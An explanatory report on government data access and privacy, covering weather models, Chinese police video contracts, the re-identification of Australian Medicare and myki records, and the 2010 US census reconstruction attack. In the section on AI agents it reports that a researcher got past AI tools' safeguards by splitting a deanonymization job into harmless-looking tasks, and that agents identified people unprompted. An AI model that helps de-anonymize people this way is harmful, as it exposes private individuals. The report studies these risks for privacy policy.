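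Every structure in the archive DeepMind used is still available to others, and the public has benefited from the company's models. The protein predictions are free, and Google also gave NOAA a starting point for its first AI forecasting systems and worked with the National Hurricane Center on the 2025 season. Google says its model helped the centre predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and strike Jamaica. Hogsett agrees that AI models indicated Melissa's likely track and strength very early, but he cautions against judging a tool by one storm and says traditional models did better in other cases.

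In August 2026 Google also published the weights of WeatherNext 2 and its hurricane models, and now allows their commercial use. But it withheld the weights of the newer WeatherNext 3 (Gear Live, 2026) and offers that model's forecasts through its own products.

| Weather model | Developer | Open weights? | Commercial use of the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIFS ENS v2 | ECMWF | Yes | Allowed |
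| GraphCastGFS v2 (experimental) | NOAA, from Google's GraphCast | Yes | Barred |
| WeatherNext 2 | Google | Yes, since August 2026 | Allowed |
| WeatherNext 3 | Google | No | Not available |

AlphaFold has a similar history, with an open version followed by a more restricted one. Companies have given a lot back, but they choose what to release and when, and they often keep their newest model to themselves. Competition limits this somewhat. For example, NVIDIA licenses its open weather models for commercial use (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

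The subsidy complaint is right that the public paid for the archives, but on balance that is a poor reason to close them or charge for access. A fee would probably have left large companies with less competition, because Google could have afforded almost any plausible amount and many universities could not. ECMWF's approach looks better, because it kept the skills and equipment to train its own model on its own archive and now offers the public a free alternative that doesn't depend on any company's goodwill.

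Agencies have more bargaining power when they offer something a company can't download. Google needed expert forecasters as well as data for its hurricane model, and the National Hurricane Center helped develop and test it. Before the work begins, an agency that lends its staff this way could reasonably ask for open weights, or at least guaranteed use of later versions.

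## Police video in China: government data as an advantage for contractors

Chinese police forces hold street video in which cameras capture the same people repeatedly. Companies can't download this video and usually get to work with it only by winning a police contract. This is selective private access, in which a government shares data only with the companies it hires. Unlike controlled access, it offers outside researchers no way to apply. Economists have used the Chinese contracts to estimate what government data is worth to a company. They found that companies benefited commercially, and in later work they found signs that the technology helped local governments suppress protest.

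### What the contracts gave firms

Face-recognition software learns from many images of each person, taken from different angles. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) identified 7,837 Chinese firms that make this software and searched for their names in almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found that 1,095 of the firms had won at least one contract. Most of these firms won their first from a public security agency, usually a police force. In 2018, for example, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. A firm doing such work can train its software on police video, and possibly on photographs labelled with names.

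The researchers could not see how much video each firm received, so they estimated it from the number of high-resolution cameras per person that the contracting prefecture (an administrative area, usually around a city) had bought by the date of the contract. They classed contracts from prefectures above the median as data-rich and those from prefectures below it as data-scarce. They used cameras per person because a dense network films the same face several times, which makes the video better for training.

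The study's evidence is weakest on whether contractors actually received police video. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* reports that the contracts "presumably" came with access to local video. That is plausible, since the founder of a leading Chinese AI company said in 2019 that government data was the biggest source of data for such firms. But camera density shows only how much video a police force could have shared.

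### Comparing data-rich and data-scarce contracts

Chinese firms must register new software with a ministry, and the researchers used these records to count each firm's products. They trained a text classifier to sort the products by intended customer, such as a shop or a government office. Its labels matched human labels about 72% of the time, so the split between commercial and government products is approximate. The count also doesn't measure sales.

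The study's method, called triple differences, makes three comparisons at once:

1. It compares each firm's output before and after its first police contract. This removes lasting differences between firms, such as better management.
2. It compares firms that won their contracts at different dates. This removes growth that the whole industry shared.
3. It compares the change after data-rich contracts with the change after data-scarce ones. Both kinds of contract bring money and a police customer, so any remaining gap should come from the extra data.

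| Estimated increase in products, three years after the first contract | Data-scarce | Data-rich | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

The commercial gap equals about 20% of what these firms had produced before their contracts. The paper puts the government gap at 51.9%, but it would be about 37% if measured against the average of 7.8 government products before the contract. The 95% confidence interval for the commercial gap is wide, running from about 0.8 to 2.9 products. That gap also grew unevenly, falling from 1.0 products after one year to 0.5 after eighteen months, then rising to 0.8 after two years.

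The extra data accounts for only about a quarter of the commercial increase among firms with data-rich contracts, and the rest came with any police contract. But data-scarce contracts presumably included some video too, so the full contribution of the data may be larger.

In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, a set of slides discussing an early draft, Bombardini (2021) credited the work and a companion paper as the first to show that government purchases of AI software have important effects on commercial AI.

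### Why police work did not crowd out commercial work

A police contract could easily have reduced a firm's commercial output, because an engineer who is building a police system isn't building one for shops. Beraja and colleagues set out the possibilities in a simple model:

commercial software = F(government data, private data, shared tools, staff and equipment)

F stands for whatever process turns these inputs into products. More government data raises output directly. It can also lead the firm to build better tools for handling data, which raises output further, or draw staff away to police work, which lowers it. It may also replace private data that the firm would otherwise have used. The 1.9 extra products are the net result of these effects.

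Firms gain directly because they can use the same data twice. Police want software that follows a face from one camera to the next, and shops want software that recognizes returning customers. The problems are similar enough that much of the solution to one works for the other. David Yang, one of the researchers, calls this "algorithm spillover" in Harvard Magazine.

The firm can benefit without keeping the video. If the law or the contract forbids it to copy the footage, it may still be able to reuse the algorithm it trained on that footage. An agency that gets all its records back may therefore still have given away much of their commercial value. The study's results can't separate the benefit of keeping the footage from the benefit of reusing the algorithm.

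### Could something other than data explain the gap?

Firms with data-rich contracts were older and larger from the start and had already produced more software. Their average capitalisation was $35.3 million, against $19.9 million for the other group. But output in the two groups had not been diverging before the contracts, and controlling for age, funding and earlier output hardly changed the result.

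They also tested whether data-rich contracts had a larger effect for reasons other than the data. Such contracts might pay more, come from richer cities with more customers, or involve different work, but controlling for the contract's value, local income and the wording of the task made no real difference. To test whether reputation explained the result, they looked at subsidiaries whose parent group had already won a government contract through another subsidiary. Customers should learn little about such a firm from another win, yet data-rich contracts still had a larger effect. The result also held when they excluded Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections may be worth most, and when they excluded contracts from a firm's home province.

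Learning by doing is harder to rule out. A firm that handles large amounts of video may become better at managing data, and firms with data-rich contracts did go on to release more software for storing and moving it. The researchers controlled for how much of this software each firm had made before its contract, assuming that experienced firms would learn the most from the extra data, and the estimate barely changed. This test is indirect, though, because it measures a firm's skill before the contract and not what it learned afterwards. A police force with many cameras may also be a more demanding customer in ways that the contract's wording does not show. The data probably did help, but the exact figure of 1.9 products is less certain.

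### Did the technology strengthen political control?

Police also used the same contracts to respond to unrest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected news records of 9,267 protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They found that police bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after local unrest. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely figures usually vary) raised purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations.

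It is harder to find out whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy more of this technology where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make the software appear to cause protests. To avoid this problem, the researchers used local weather conditions that make unrest more likely for reasons unrelated to police budgets. If the technology suppresses unrest, such weather should lead to a smaller increase in incidents in places that have already bought a lot of it.

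A stock of police AI one standard deviation larger cut the effect of weather on unrest by about a quarter, and a larger combined stock of AI and new cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, which suggests that the reduction came from the software. AI bought by other public bodies, such as banks, hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects better governance in the places that bought AI.

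The main estimate is fairly imprecise and is statistically significant at the 5% level in only two of four versions. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI. Their measure of unrest includes demands for aid or a change of policy, so a fall in measured unrest partly reflects fewer people making demands of their government. The study does not measure arrests, other harms to individuals, or any reduction in crime.

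Contracts that followed unrest also helped the firms that won them. Over the next two years, these firms released about ten more products than they otherwise would have, roughly half of them commercial. They were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms with contracts from other agencies in the same areas, a large difference given that few Chinese facial-recognition firms export at all. However, this difference reflects everything a police contract brings, including the revenue.

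### Sales to other governments

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China exported the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. China was more likely to sell to autocracies and weak democracies, by about 22 percentage points after allowing for its pattern of trade in other advanced technologies, but the United States showed no such tendency.

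Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more from China in years when they had more unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest raised the estimated likelihood of a purchase by 7 to 10 percentage points, though the lowest estimate is only borderline significant. Purchases had not been rising before the unrest. Mature democracies did not buy more from China during unrest, and unrest did not lead the other governments to buy more from the United States.

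The evidence about what happened after these purchases is much weaker. Among non-democratic and weakly democratic countries that bought a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, 1 of 21 later became an established democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that bought less. With so few countries, the difference could easily be due to chance. Election quality also declined more in countries that bought more, but Beraja and colleagues do not attribute the decline to the technology. These governments also bought more Chinese weapons during unrest, so the software was probably one of several purchases by rulers who were already tightening control.

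Police data is also only one possible reason for China's lead. Chinese AI firms receive subsidies, and the government may promote exports as foreign policy. Three of the 23 American companies in the data have announced limits on sales of this kind, but the Chinese pattern was visible before the first did so in 2018. The list of deals comes largely from company announcements and news reports, which may miss sales that firms prefer not to publicize.

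### Who gains from selective access

The data went mainly to firms that were already better established. Facial-recognition firms with a government contract had an average capitalisation of $22.8 million, while those without one averaged $5.1 million and were more than four years younger. Free Landsat images brought many newcomers into research, but a young Chinese firm without a police contract had no comparable way to get street video. Beraja and colleagues warn that giving data to chosen firms could discourage others from entering the industry and slow its growth.

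The later study of unrest found no harm to firms that never won a contract. Such firms produced slightly more commercial software if they belonged to the same corporate group as a winner. This is reassuring about existing rivals, but it doesn't show how many companies never started because they could not get the data.

The comparison is between contractors with more data and contractors with less, so it doesn't show whether publishing the video would have produced more innovation. Publication would have let every firm train on the footage, but it would also have given strangers a permanent record of where millions of people had been. Removing names would not help much, since faces identify people, and blurring the faces would make the video useless for this kind of training.

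The research compares firms within China, so it does not establish that strict privacy laws may hold back Western AI companies, as Harvard Magazine suggests. The magazine also says that facial-recognition firms have "languished" in the United States and Europe, which is hard to reconcile with the 215 American export deals. Yang, more cautiously, says the economic value of data belongs in the debate, and suggests treating access to government data as infrastructure, like roads, while keeping basic privacy protections.

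*Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), the working-paper version of the contracts study, argued that governments may be justified in providing data when firms can reuse it widely and "citizens' privacy concerns are limited." The second condition is hard to check in China. People can't avoid street cameras, and those with the most to fear from the police have good reason not to complain, so a lack of complaints would be poor evidence of consent.

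The economic argument could also apply to other data that governments hold in bulk, such as health records, and to company partnerships like those in the US Genesis Mission, a programme built on federal research data. An agency whose data is too sensitive to publish could let any qualified firm train models in a secure research environment on the same terms, rather than choosing a single firm, and check the models before they leave. That would be fairer to small firms, but it would not protect protesters, because the police already have the video and would still be the customer.

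## Australia's Medicare records: an open release that was re-identified

In August 2016, Australia's Department of Health published the medical billing records of about a tenth of the population on a public website that did not require users to register. The department had removed names and blurred dates. Within six weeks, three computer scientists at the University of Melbourne had recovered doctors' ID numbers from the file, and they later identified several patients by name. The case therefore tests whether such measures can make detailed health records safe to publish.

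### What the department published

Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, covers almost every resident. *Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017) describes the release as publicly reimbursed medical and pharmaceutical bills from 1984 to 2014 for about 2.9 million people. The federal privacy commissioner's report, *Publication of MBS/PBS data* (OAIC, 2018), gives a figure of about 2.5 million people and dates the prescription records only from 2003. Both describe a 10% sample of patients. The file had about three billion lines.

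Each patient's record gave a code number, sex, year of birth and region. Each bill showed the date, the price and an item code, and bills for medical services also had a code number for the doctor. Some item codes are for ordinary services such as a GP visit, but others reveal that the patient takes HIV drugs.

The department scrambled the ID numbers of patients and doctors, merged the states into four regions, and dropped rarely used items and patients older than 100. It shifted dates by up to two weeks either way. According to the commissioner, each patient's dates all moved by the same number of days, which let researchers study the intervals between treatments.

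The department released the data to get better evidence on which treatments work and what they cost, and said that health researchers had widely welcomed the release. The government had supplied similar prescription data to approved research organisations since 2005, but fewer than 20 clients used it in 2016. People downloaded the open version about 1,500 times in a month. Download counts don't measure research, however, and the file was online too briefly to show what studies it would have produced.

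### Why the doctors' numbers were recoverable

The department replaced each doctor's number with the output of a pseudorandom number generator, a formula that turns a starting value (the seed) into a number that looks random. It used the doctor's own number as the seed, and the same seed always gives the same result, so the protection depended on outsiders not knowing the formula. Anyone who worked it out could reverse the process, or try every possible doctor's number and see which results appeared in the file.

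The department had described the method online, and Culnane and colleagues guessed the details it left out. Twitter users had discussed the same weakness weeks earlier. The researchers reported it on 8 September 2016, and the department took the data down that day. Assigning each doctor a random number would have avoided the problem. The researchers still think the department was right to publish its method, because this let outsiders find the mistake.

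Better scrambling would have protected the doctors but not the patients, because the researchers identified patients through a linkage attack, without decrypting their numbers. Sweeney had used the same kind of attack to identify Governor Weld's hospital record.

### Finding patients from public facts

Teague began by searching for herself. The file contained 17,310 women born in the same year as her. Of these, 59 had given birth in the same two years as she had, and 23 of those were in her home state. None had dates close enough to match, so Teague was not in the sample. The result also meant that anyone who knew her children's birthdays could have picked out her record if it had been there.

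The team then counted how many mothers were exposed in this way. They treated two women as indistinguishable if the women were born in the same year and had always given birth within four weeks of each other. (Two identical dates could end up four weeks apart if one was moved two weeks forward and the other two weeks back.) More than 55,000 women matched nobody else in the sample. The researchers repeated the count with wider date shifts.

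| Largest date shift, either way | Mothers who matched nobody else |
| --- | --- |
| 14 days (as published) | more than 55,000 |
| 28 days | about 30,000 |
| 90 days | more than 9,000 |

A 90-day shift would ruin many studies of pregnancy and still leave thousands of women unique. The published file may also have been more revealing than the first row suggests, because the researchers allowed each date to move separately in their count. If all of a patient's dates moved together, as the commissioner reported, the file still contained the exact number of days between two births.

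These women were unique within a tenth of the population, but might not be unique in the whole country. To test how often they could link a record to a named person, the researchers read Wikipedia pages and news stories about public figures. They wrote 43 queries based on the childbirths, footballers' injuries and politicians' operations they found. Seven queries matched exactly one record, three for childbirths and four for surgery.

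About three of the seven matches are probably coincidences, because a 10% sample should include only about four of the 43 people. This fits the researchers' estimate that three or four of the matches are right.

### How a second dataset raised confidence

A match can be wrong because the real person may be among the 90% of patients left out of the sample. Another government department had removed some of this doubt by publishing a table of how many times each medical item was billed across the whole population, by month, state and ten-year age group. The table contained no individual records, but it could show that only one person had a certain treatment.

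Suppose a newspaper reports that a man in his sixties had a rare operation in Queensland in May, and only one record in the sample fits. That record could belong to another patient. But if the table shows only one such operation for that age group in May, and none in April or June, the record must be his, because no other patient's date could have been shifted into May.

Culnane and colleagues found 91,522 isolated entries of this kind, and 4,919 of them had at least one matching record in the sample. Anyone who knew one of those patients and the treatment could be certain of the match. This is an example of the mosaic effect, because a table of harmless counts turned thousands of possible matches into certain ones. That certainty assumes the table was complete. For 64 of the 4,919 entries, the sample held two or three matching records, which should be impossible with a complete table, so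 the researchers suspect it had omissions.

The table helped less with the seven matches to named people. It didn't help with the three based on childbirths, and for the four based on surgery, the chance of error was still as high as 50%, 67%, 80% and 90% in the worst case. It also helped to show that a record that had seemed to belong to a senator was someone else's. The senator's tuberculosis was public knowledge, but the table showed four tuberculosis tests for that state, period and age group.

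Some companies could re-identify patients much more effectively than researchers using newspapers. A private health insurer knows much of what Medicare paid for its customers. Of the 2.1 million patients with records in 2014, nearly 900,000 had a unique yearly total of Medicare medical benefits. An insurer could use such totals to find a customer's record and read decades of medical history, and the customer would probably never know.

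### What the privacy commissioner decided

In March 2018 the commissioner found that the department had broken three of Australia's privacy principles. It had disclosed personal information about doctors and had prepared the whole file without adequate safeguards. The department could not produce a formal decision to publish. Its scrambling method dated from the mid-1990s, and the department had relied on an earlier expert review of prescription data supplied to approved organisations.

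That review had considered the risk of sharing the data with approved organisations, which had to explain their research, apply again for each new use, and follow rules on storing and destroying the data. Open release removed those protections and left only de-identification.

The commissioner also decided that patients were not "reasonably identifiable", so the file did not legally contain their personal information. In the commissioner's view, an attacker would need to know unusual facts about a patient or a very full medical history, and would then struggle to rule out a coincidental match. Culnane and colleagues thought the attack was much easier, and within reach of someone with a computing undergraduate's skills.

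The commissioner was probably right that the risk to an average patient was low, but the risk was uneven. It was greatest for people whose births or operations were public, or whose former partner or insurer knew the dates. Sampling fully protected the 90% of people left out of the release but did little for those included. The two sides were closer on policy than they seemed, since the OAIC doubted that such a detailed file could be made safe for open release and still be useful. It suggested limiting such data to trusted recipients, which the department had already begun to do.

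### The proposal to make re-identification a crime

Twenty days after the department withdrew the file, the Attorney-General, George Brandis, announced that re-identifying published government data would become a crime. The bill reached Parliament on 12 October 2016, and its offences would have applied from 29 September, the day after the announcement (Neilsen, 2017, *Privacy Amendment (Re-identification Offence) Bill 2016*). Offenders would have faced up to two years in prison, according to iTnews' *Govt could lose its battle to criminalise data re-identification*.

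The government argued that nobody can guarantee that de-identification will hold, and that the benefits of open data justify some risk. It said a criminal penalty would deter people from exploiting any remaining weaknesses. It also said most university researchers would be exempt because their universities are state bodies, and that the minister could exempt others. An Australian Senate committee accepted these arguments in *Key issues*, a chapter of its February 2017 report, and recommended that the bill pass.

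An equal number of Labor and Greens senators dissented. They objected that the bill would punish people who found a badly prepared file, but not the agency that published it. They also opposed the bill's backdating and its requirement that defendants produce evidence that they were exempt. Researchers at the Australian National University, a federal body, could not be sure they were exempt. According to one submission, if honest researchers stopped looking for weaknesses, criminals and foreign spies would find them first.

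The bill could have deterred some curious employers or jealous partners, but it would have done little to stop the attackers who could do the most damage. It had no force against people overseas. Culnane and colleagues described how an insurer might get around it. The insurer could remove the names from its own database, link that database to the Medicare file, draw conclusions about each customer, delete the Medicare file, and restore the names.

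The bill never passed, and the Melbourne researchers' later *Privacy Act Submission* described it as expired. A review of the Privacy Act then suggested reviving it with changes, as InnovationAus' *Govt has another go at criminalising data re-identification* reported. The Australian Government agreed only to consult further on an offence of *malicious* re-identification in its *Government Response* (2023). Parliament amended the Act in 2024. Among the changes, the Attorney-General's Department highlights new offences for doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to harm them) and a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy, but not a re-identification offence.

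Limiting the crime of re-identification to malicious acts would meet the main objection by protecting researchers who report a weakness. But investigators would still have to find the offender among people who downloaded the file anonymously. Under controlled access, an agency knows who has the data and can have them sign an agreement that forbids re-identification.

### Travel records in Victoria

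The state of Victoria made a similar mistake two years later. In July 2018 its transport agency gave a data science competition the records of 15.1 million myki cards, the smart cards that passengers touch on a reader when they start or end a trip. *Disclosure of myki travel information* (2019), a report by the state regulator, OVIC, describes 1.8 billion touches over three years, timed to the second. The agency had replaced the card numbers but kept each card's trips together. The organisers posted the file publicly online and told competitors to use it however they liked.

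The same three researchers found it there. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2019), in *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off*, describe how they worked outwards from what they already knew:

1. Two of them looked for their own cards. For one, the time of a single trip left 48 candidates, and adding a second trip left only the right card.
2. They looked for an acquaintance who had once shared a tram with one of them. Four cards had touched on at the right moment. Two were concession cards and one had hardly been used, so the fourth had to be the acquaintance's.
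3. They looked for a stranger, a state politician who often tweeted about catching trains. Eighteen tweets fitted one card, and three of them would have been enough to find it.

Both men agreed to appear in the study. Once an attacker has found a person's card in the file, they can see where that person goes and when, for up to three years. That is especially dangerous for someone hiding from a violent partner.

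Less precise times would have given only partial protection. In a single week of data, researchers could identify more than 60% of cards from the stops of two trips and their times rounded to five minutes. With only the stops and dates, they could still identify almost 30% from three trips.

The agency had dismissed this risk because it thought an attacker would need "basically a travel diary", which colleagues, former partners and Twitter can all supply. OVIC found that the agency had broken state privacy law, and ordered its successor, the Department of Transport, to write rules for releasing data and train its staff. The department rejected the finding, according to Computerworld. Police had judged that officers and politicians were in little danger.

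The regulator thought travellers could reasonably be identified, although the federal commissioner had decided the opposite about Medicare patients. The decisions may have differed partly because the travel file covered most passengers, so a unique match was much less likely to be a coincidence.

The travel data was hard to withdraw. One competitor reposted the whole file on a blog, where it stayed until January 2019. The regulator decided against recommending a public warning, because passengers could see their last six months of trips online and might have used them to repeat the attack. The competition's organisers had told entrants that re-identification was an offence, but they were referring to the federal bill, which had not passed and would not generally have covered state data.

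New South Wales had published similar data more safely in 2016. It released only the number of cards used at each place in each 15-minute period, and altered the counts using differential privacy. It also paid the Melbourne researchers to look for weaknesses before publication. The data can't be used to follow a card from one trip to the next, which protects passengers but makes the data much less useful for studying journeys.

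### Was poor de-identification to blame?

Defenders of de-identification argue that attacks mostly succeed against badly prepared files. Their standard source is *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011). According to *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025), the review found only six attacks on health data, and most of the re-identified data had not met existing standards. In the one health dataset that had met them, the attack succeeded for 0.013% of records.

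That low figure probably comes from a single experiment, the federal test that Barth-Jones cites. In *Correction*, El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) added that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics, and disclosed that all four reviewers did paid consulting on de-identification. Readers of the original paper should have known about the company, though these interests don't make the reviewers' count wrong.

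The Medicare file partly supports their argument. The scrambling was poor, and the department sought no new outside advice on it. But the matches to patients did not depend on the scrambling, and blurring the dates six times as much would still have left more than 9,000 mothers with unique records. A stricter standard could have protected them by removing most of the dates, but that would also have removed the treatment histories that made the file valuable. The main problem was how detailed the records were, and better technique would have reduced that problem but not solved it.

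Nobody has documented an injury to a patient from the release. After ten years and 1,500 downloads, this suggests that few people have tried to exploit the file. But the lack of documented injuries is weak evidence of safety, as it was for the American hospital databases, because in 2019 the researchers knew of no patient whom the government had notified.

### AI agents make the search cheaper

Earlier re-identification attacks were slow. The Melbourne team, for example, had to read news stories one at a time and translate each into billing codes. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes the need for this kind of expert labour as a practical barrier that AI agents can now lower, because they can search for evidence and reason about it themselves.

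In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tested this on interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published without names. Using ordinary AI tools and a few plain instructions, Li linked 6 of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, and in some cases to one person. The tools' safeguards did not prevent this because Li could split the job into harmless-looking tasks. In *AgentDoxx* (2026), another system identified 9 of 33 scientists from the same collection.

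Those rates probably don't apply to Medicare bills. Scientists talking about their research leave clues that are easy to search for, whereas a billing record is a list of codes. But an agent could gather public facts about thousands of people, while the Melbourne team needed a lot of effort to do this for 43 queries. The copies people downloaded in 2016 are therefore riskier now than they were then, even if nobody has published anything new about the patients.

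AI agents also complicate the case for making re-identification a crime. *AgentDoxx* cites research in which AI systems identified people during ordinary analysis without being asked. The 2016 bill exempted accidental re-identification, so it would not have covered such cases unless the user then knowingly disclosed the result.

Agencies can use the same technology to test a file before they release it. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) proposes that a hospital simulate an attack on its patient summaries. For each summary, a language model extracts clues and ranks possible patients. The method then produces a shortlist that contains the right person with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the shortlist is too short, the hospital edits or withholds the summary. Guidance in Ontario, Canada, uses a risk threshold of 0.09, which corresponds to a group of about eleven people.

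Such a test covers only the attack and outside information that the hospital simulates, so it doesn't account for data that someone publishes later. Methods based on past attacks have a similar weakness. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* (2026) grades risk using research published up to November 2024, before the experiments with AI agents described here.

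For records as detailed as Medicare's, a secure research environment is the better choice because it can stop users from bringing in a second dataset to link. According to the 2025 paper on clinical text, researchers have not described any other way to re-identify people that works when an agency prevents linking and strictly controls access. Approved users can still leak data, as the UK Biobank case shows, but the agency at least knows who they are.

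## The 2010 United States census: rebuilding individual records from published tables

Unlike Australia's health department, which published a record for each patient, the US Census Bureau mostly publishes tables of counts, such as the number of women aged 30 to 34 on a city block. Statistical agencies long assumed that combining people into totals protected their privacy. According to *Equitable differential privacy*, the Bureau tested this assumption in 2018 and found that it could turn many of its own 2010 tables back into individual records. It then added random errors to the 2020 figures, a method that the US government banned in June 2026.

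### How counts turn back into records

If a census office reports that two people live on a block and their average age is 35, either of them can work out the other's age. *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale, 2019) gives this as its simplest example. An outsider needs more statistics, but each one acts as an equation, and enough of them leave only one solution.

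Suppose a block has three residents. The published tables give a median age of 30 and a mean age of 35. They also show that two residents are female, with a mean age of 19. All ages are in whole years.

1. The median shows that the middle resident is 30.
2. The mean shows that the three ages add up to 105, so the youngest and oldest add up to 75. There are 31 possible pairs, from 0 and 75 to 30 and 45.
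3. The two females' ages add up to 38. The oldest resident is at least 45, so he must be the male.
4. The females are therefore the 30-year-old and the youngest resident, who is 8. That makes the male 67.

If another table shows that the block's only Asian resident is male, anyone who knows that a 67-year-old man lives there also learns his race.

The real attack used only counts. The unknowns are the numbers of residents of each type, such as non-Hispanic Asian men aged 67 to 69. Each published count is the sum of some of these unknowns, which must be non-negative whole numbers. Standard software can search for combinations that fit all the counts.

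### The Bureau's attack on its own tables

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about the 309 million people it counted in 2010. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of the published tables to rebuild each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. Some blocks were easy to rebuild. In Yankton, South Dakota, three tables showed that one block's only resident was a non-Hispanic White man aged 25 to 29. For a block in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one possible set of 16 records fitted the tables.

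The researchers also calculated how much any two solutions for a block could differ. For 70% of inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, there was only one solution. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the rebuilt records could differ from the file behind the tables. These results group ages into 38 bands, with single years up to 21 and mostly five-year ranges after that. An outsider could have done all of this without any confidential data.

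The Bureau had protected that file by swapping some households' records between locations, so it did not exactly match people's answers. Even so, 91.9% of the rebuilt records matched a real census response from the same block on sex, age band, race and ethnicity.

The researchers then ran a linkage attack, matching the rebuilt records to lists of named people by block, sex and age. Each match added a race and ethnicity to a name. They ran the attack with files the Bureau had bought from four companies around 2010, and again with names, addresses and ages from the census itself, to imitate an attacker with excellent information.

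| Attacker's list of names | People matched | Matches that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commercial files | 166.1 million | 68.5 million (41%) |
| Census-quality file | 267.8 million | 208.5 million (78%) |

The commercial files did worse largely because they were inaccurate. Only 37% of their records matched the census on a person's identity, block, sex and age band.

### Would guessing have worked as well?

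Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) strongly objected to early results from the attack in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*. The Bureau had reported that 46.48% of its rebuilt records matched a real person on block, sex, exact age, race and ethnicity, but it had not checked how many would match by chance.

Ruggles and Van Riper filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people of random age and sex. A randomly chosen combination of age and sex matched somebody on the block 52.6% of the time. Giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity on their block would be right 77.8% of the time. Together these give

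0.526 × 0.778 ≈ 0.409,

so guessing would match about 40.9% of records, not far below the Bureau's figure. They also noted that the Bureau matched more records on large blocks than on small ones. Chance would produce this pattern, because a large block is more likely to contain someone of any given age and sex.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions would fit the tables. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* showed with real 2010 data that simple statistical guesses could do about as well as the attack.

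The national figures in the Bureau's later paper support the critics. With the commercial files, guessing the most common race and ethnicity on each block gave 76.3 million correct answers, more than the attack's 68.5 million. The national match rate alone did not justify the chief scientist's description of the Bureau's early results as "conclusive, indisputable, and alarming", reported in *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy* (2021).

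Abowd and colleagues reply that an inference breaches confidentiality only if it depends on the person's own census answers. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White alone, so anyone can guess a resident's race with high confidence, even if that resident never filled in the form. Many of the attack's successes nationwide are like this, which makes it hard to see the cases where the tables revealed someone's own answers.

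The deciding test is therefore how the attack compares with guessing for people who differ from their neighbours. In blocks with only one solution, the researchers identified 3.4 million people whose race or ethnicity was not the most common on their block and who were the only person there of their sex and age band.

| Method, using the census-quality file | Correct on race and ethnicity, among people matched |
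| --- | --- |
| Attack on the 2010 tables | 95.2% |
| Guess in proportion to the block's population | 20.2% |
| Guess the block's most common race and ethnicity | 2.5% |

The 20% figure is the fairer benchmark, because guessing the most common race nearly always fails for people selected for not being of that race. The gap between 20% and 95% is still far too large to be chance, so the Bureau was right that its tables exposed people. The commercial files gave almost the same result, though they covered fewer people.

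The 95% excludes people whom the attack could not match at all. The attack correctly matched about 2.3 million of the 3.4 million people, or 68%. The researchers used confidential answers to select this group, so an outsider could not count on exactly the same success rate.

The reply to Muralidhar is that having many possible solutions protects people only if the solutions differ substantially. Most of the uncertainty is about exact ages, and even Ruggles and Van Riper accept that one set of block tables can be converted into nearly perfect records with ages given in bands. In evidence from outside the Bureau, *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* describes an attack that clearly beats guesses based on population data, and *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* reports successful attacks on Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent them.

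The critics have a better case on harm. According to *It's None of Their Damn Business*, there is no documented case of an outsider using decennial census data to reveal a particular person's answers. Ruggles and Van Riper argue that much of the information in census answers is easy to find elsewhere and not very sensitive. Abowd and colleagues respond that other tables might reveal an adopted child, a same-sex marriage or a household that exceeds its lease's occupancy limit, but they did not test this.

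### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a publication because of one person's record. A procedure M, which turns data into published statistics with some randomness, is differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and every set S of possible publications. Pr means probability. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets the limit. When it is close to zero, any given publication is almost equally likely whatever that person answered.

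Suppose an attacker knows every record on a block except one, and thinks the last resident is equally likely to be Asian or White. The published statistics can raise the attacker's confidence in either answer to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

| Epsilon | e^ε | Attacker's highest possible confidence, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99% |

For a single count, an agency can meet the limit by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε, drawn from a Laplace distribution. This works because changing one person's record changes the count by at most one. With an epsilon of 1 the average error is one person, and with 0.1 it is ten. Each further statistic uses more of the allowance, so ten counts with an epsilon of 0.1 each have a combined epsilon of up to 1.

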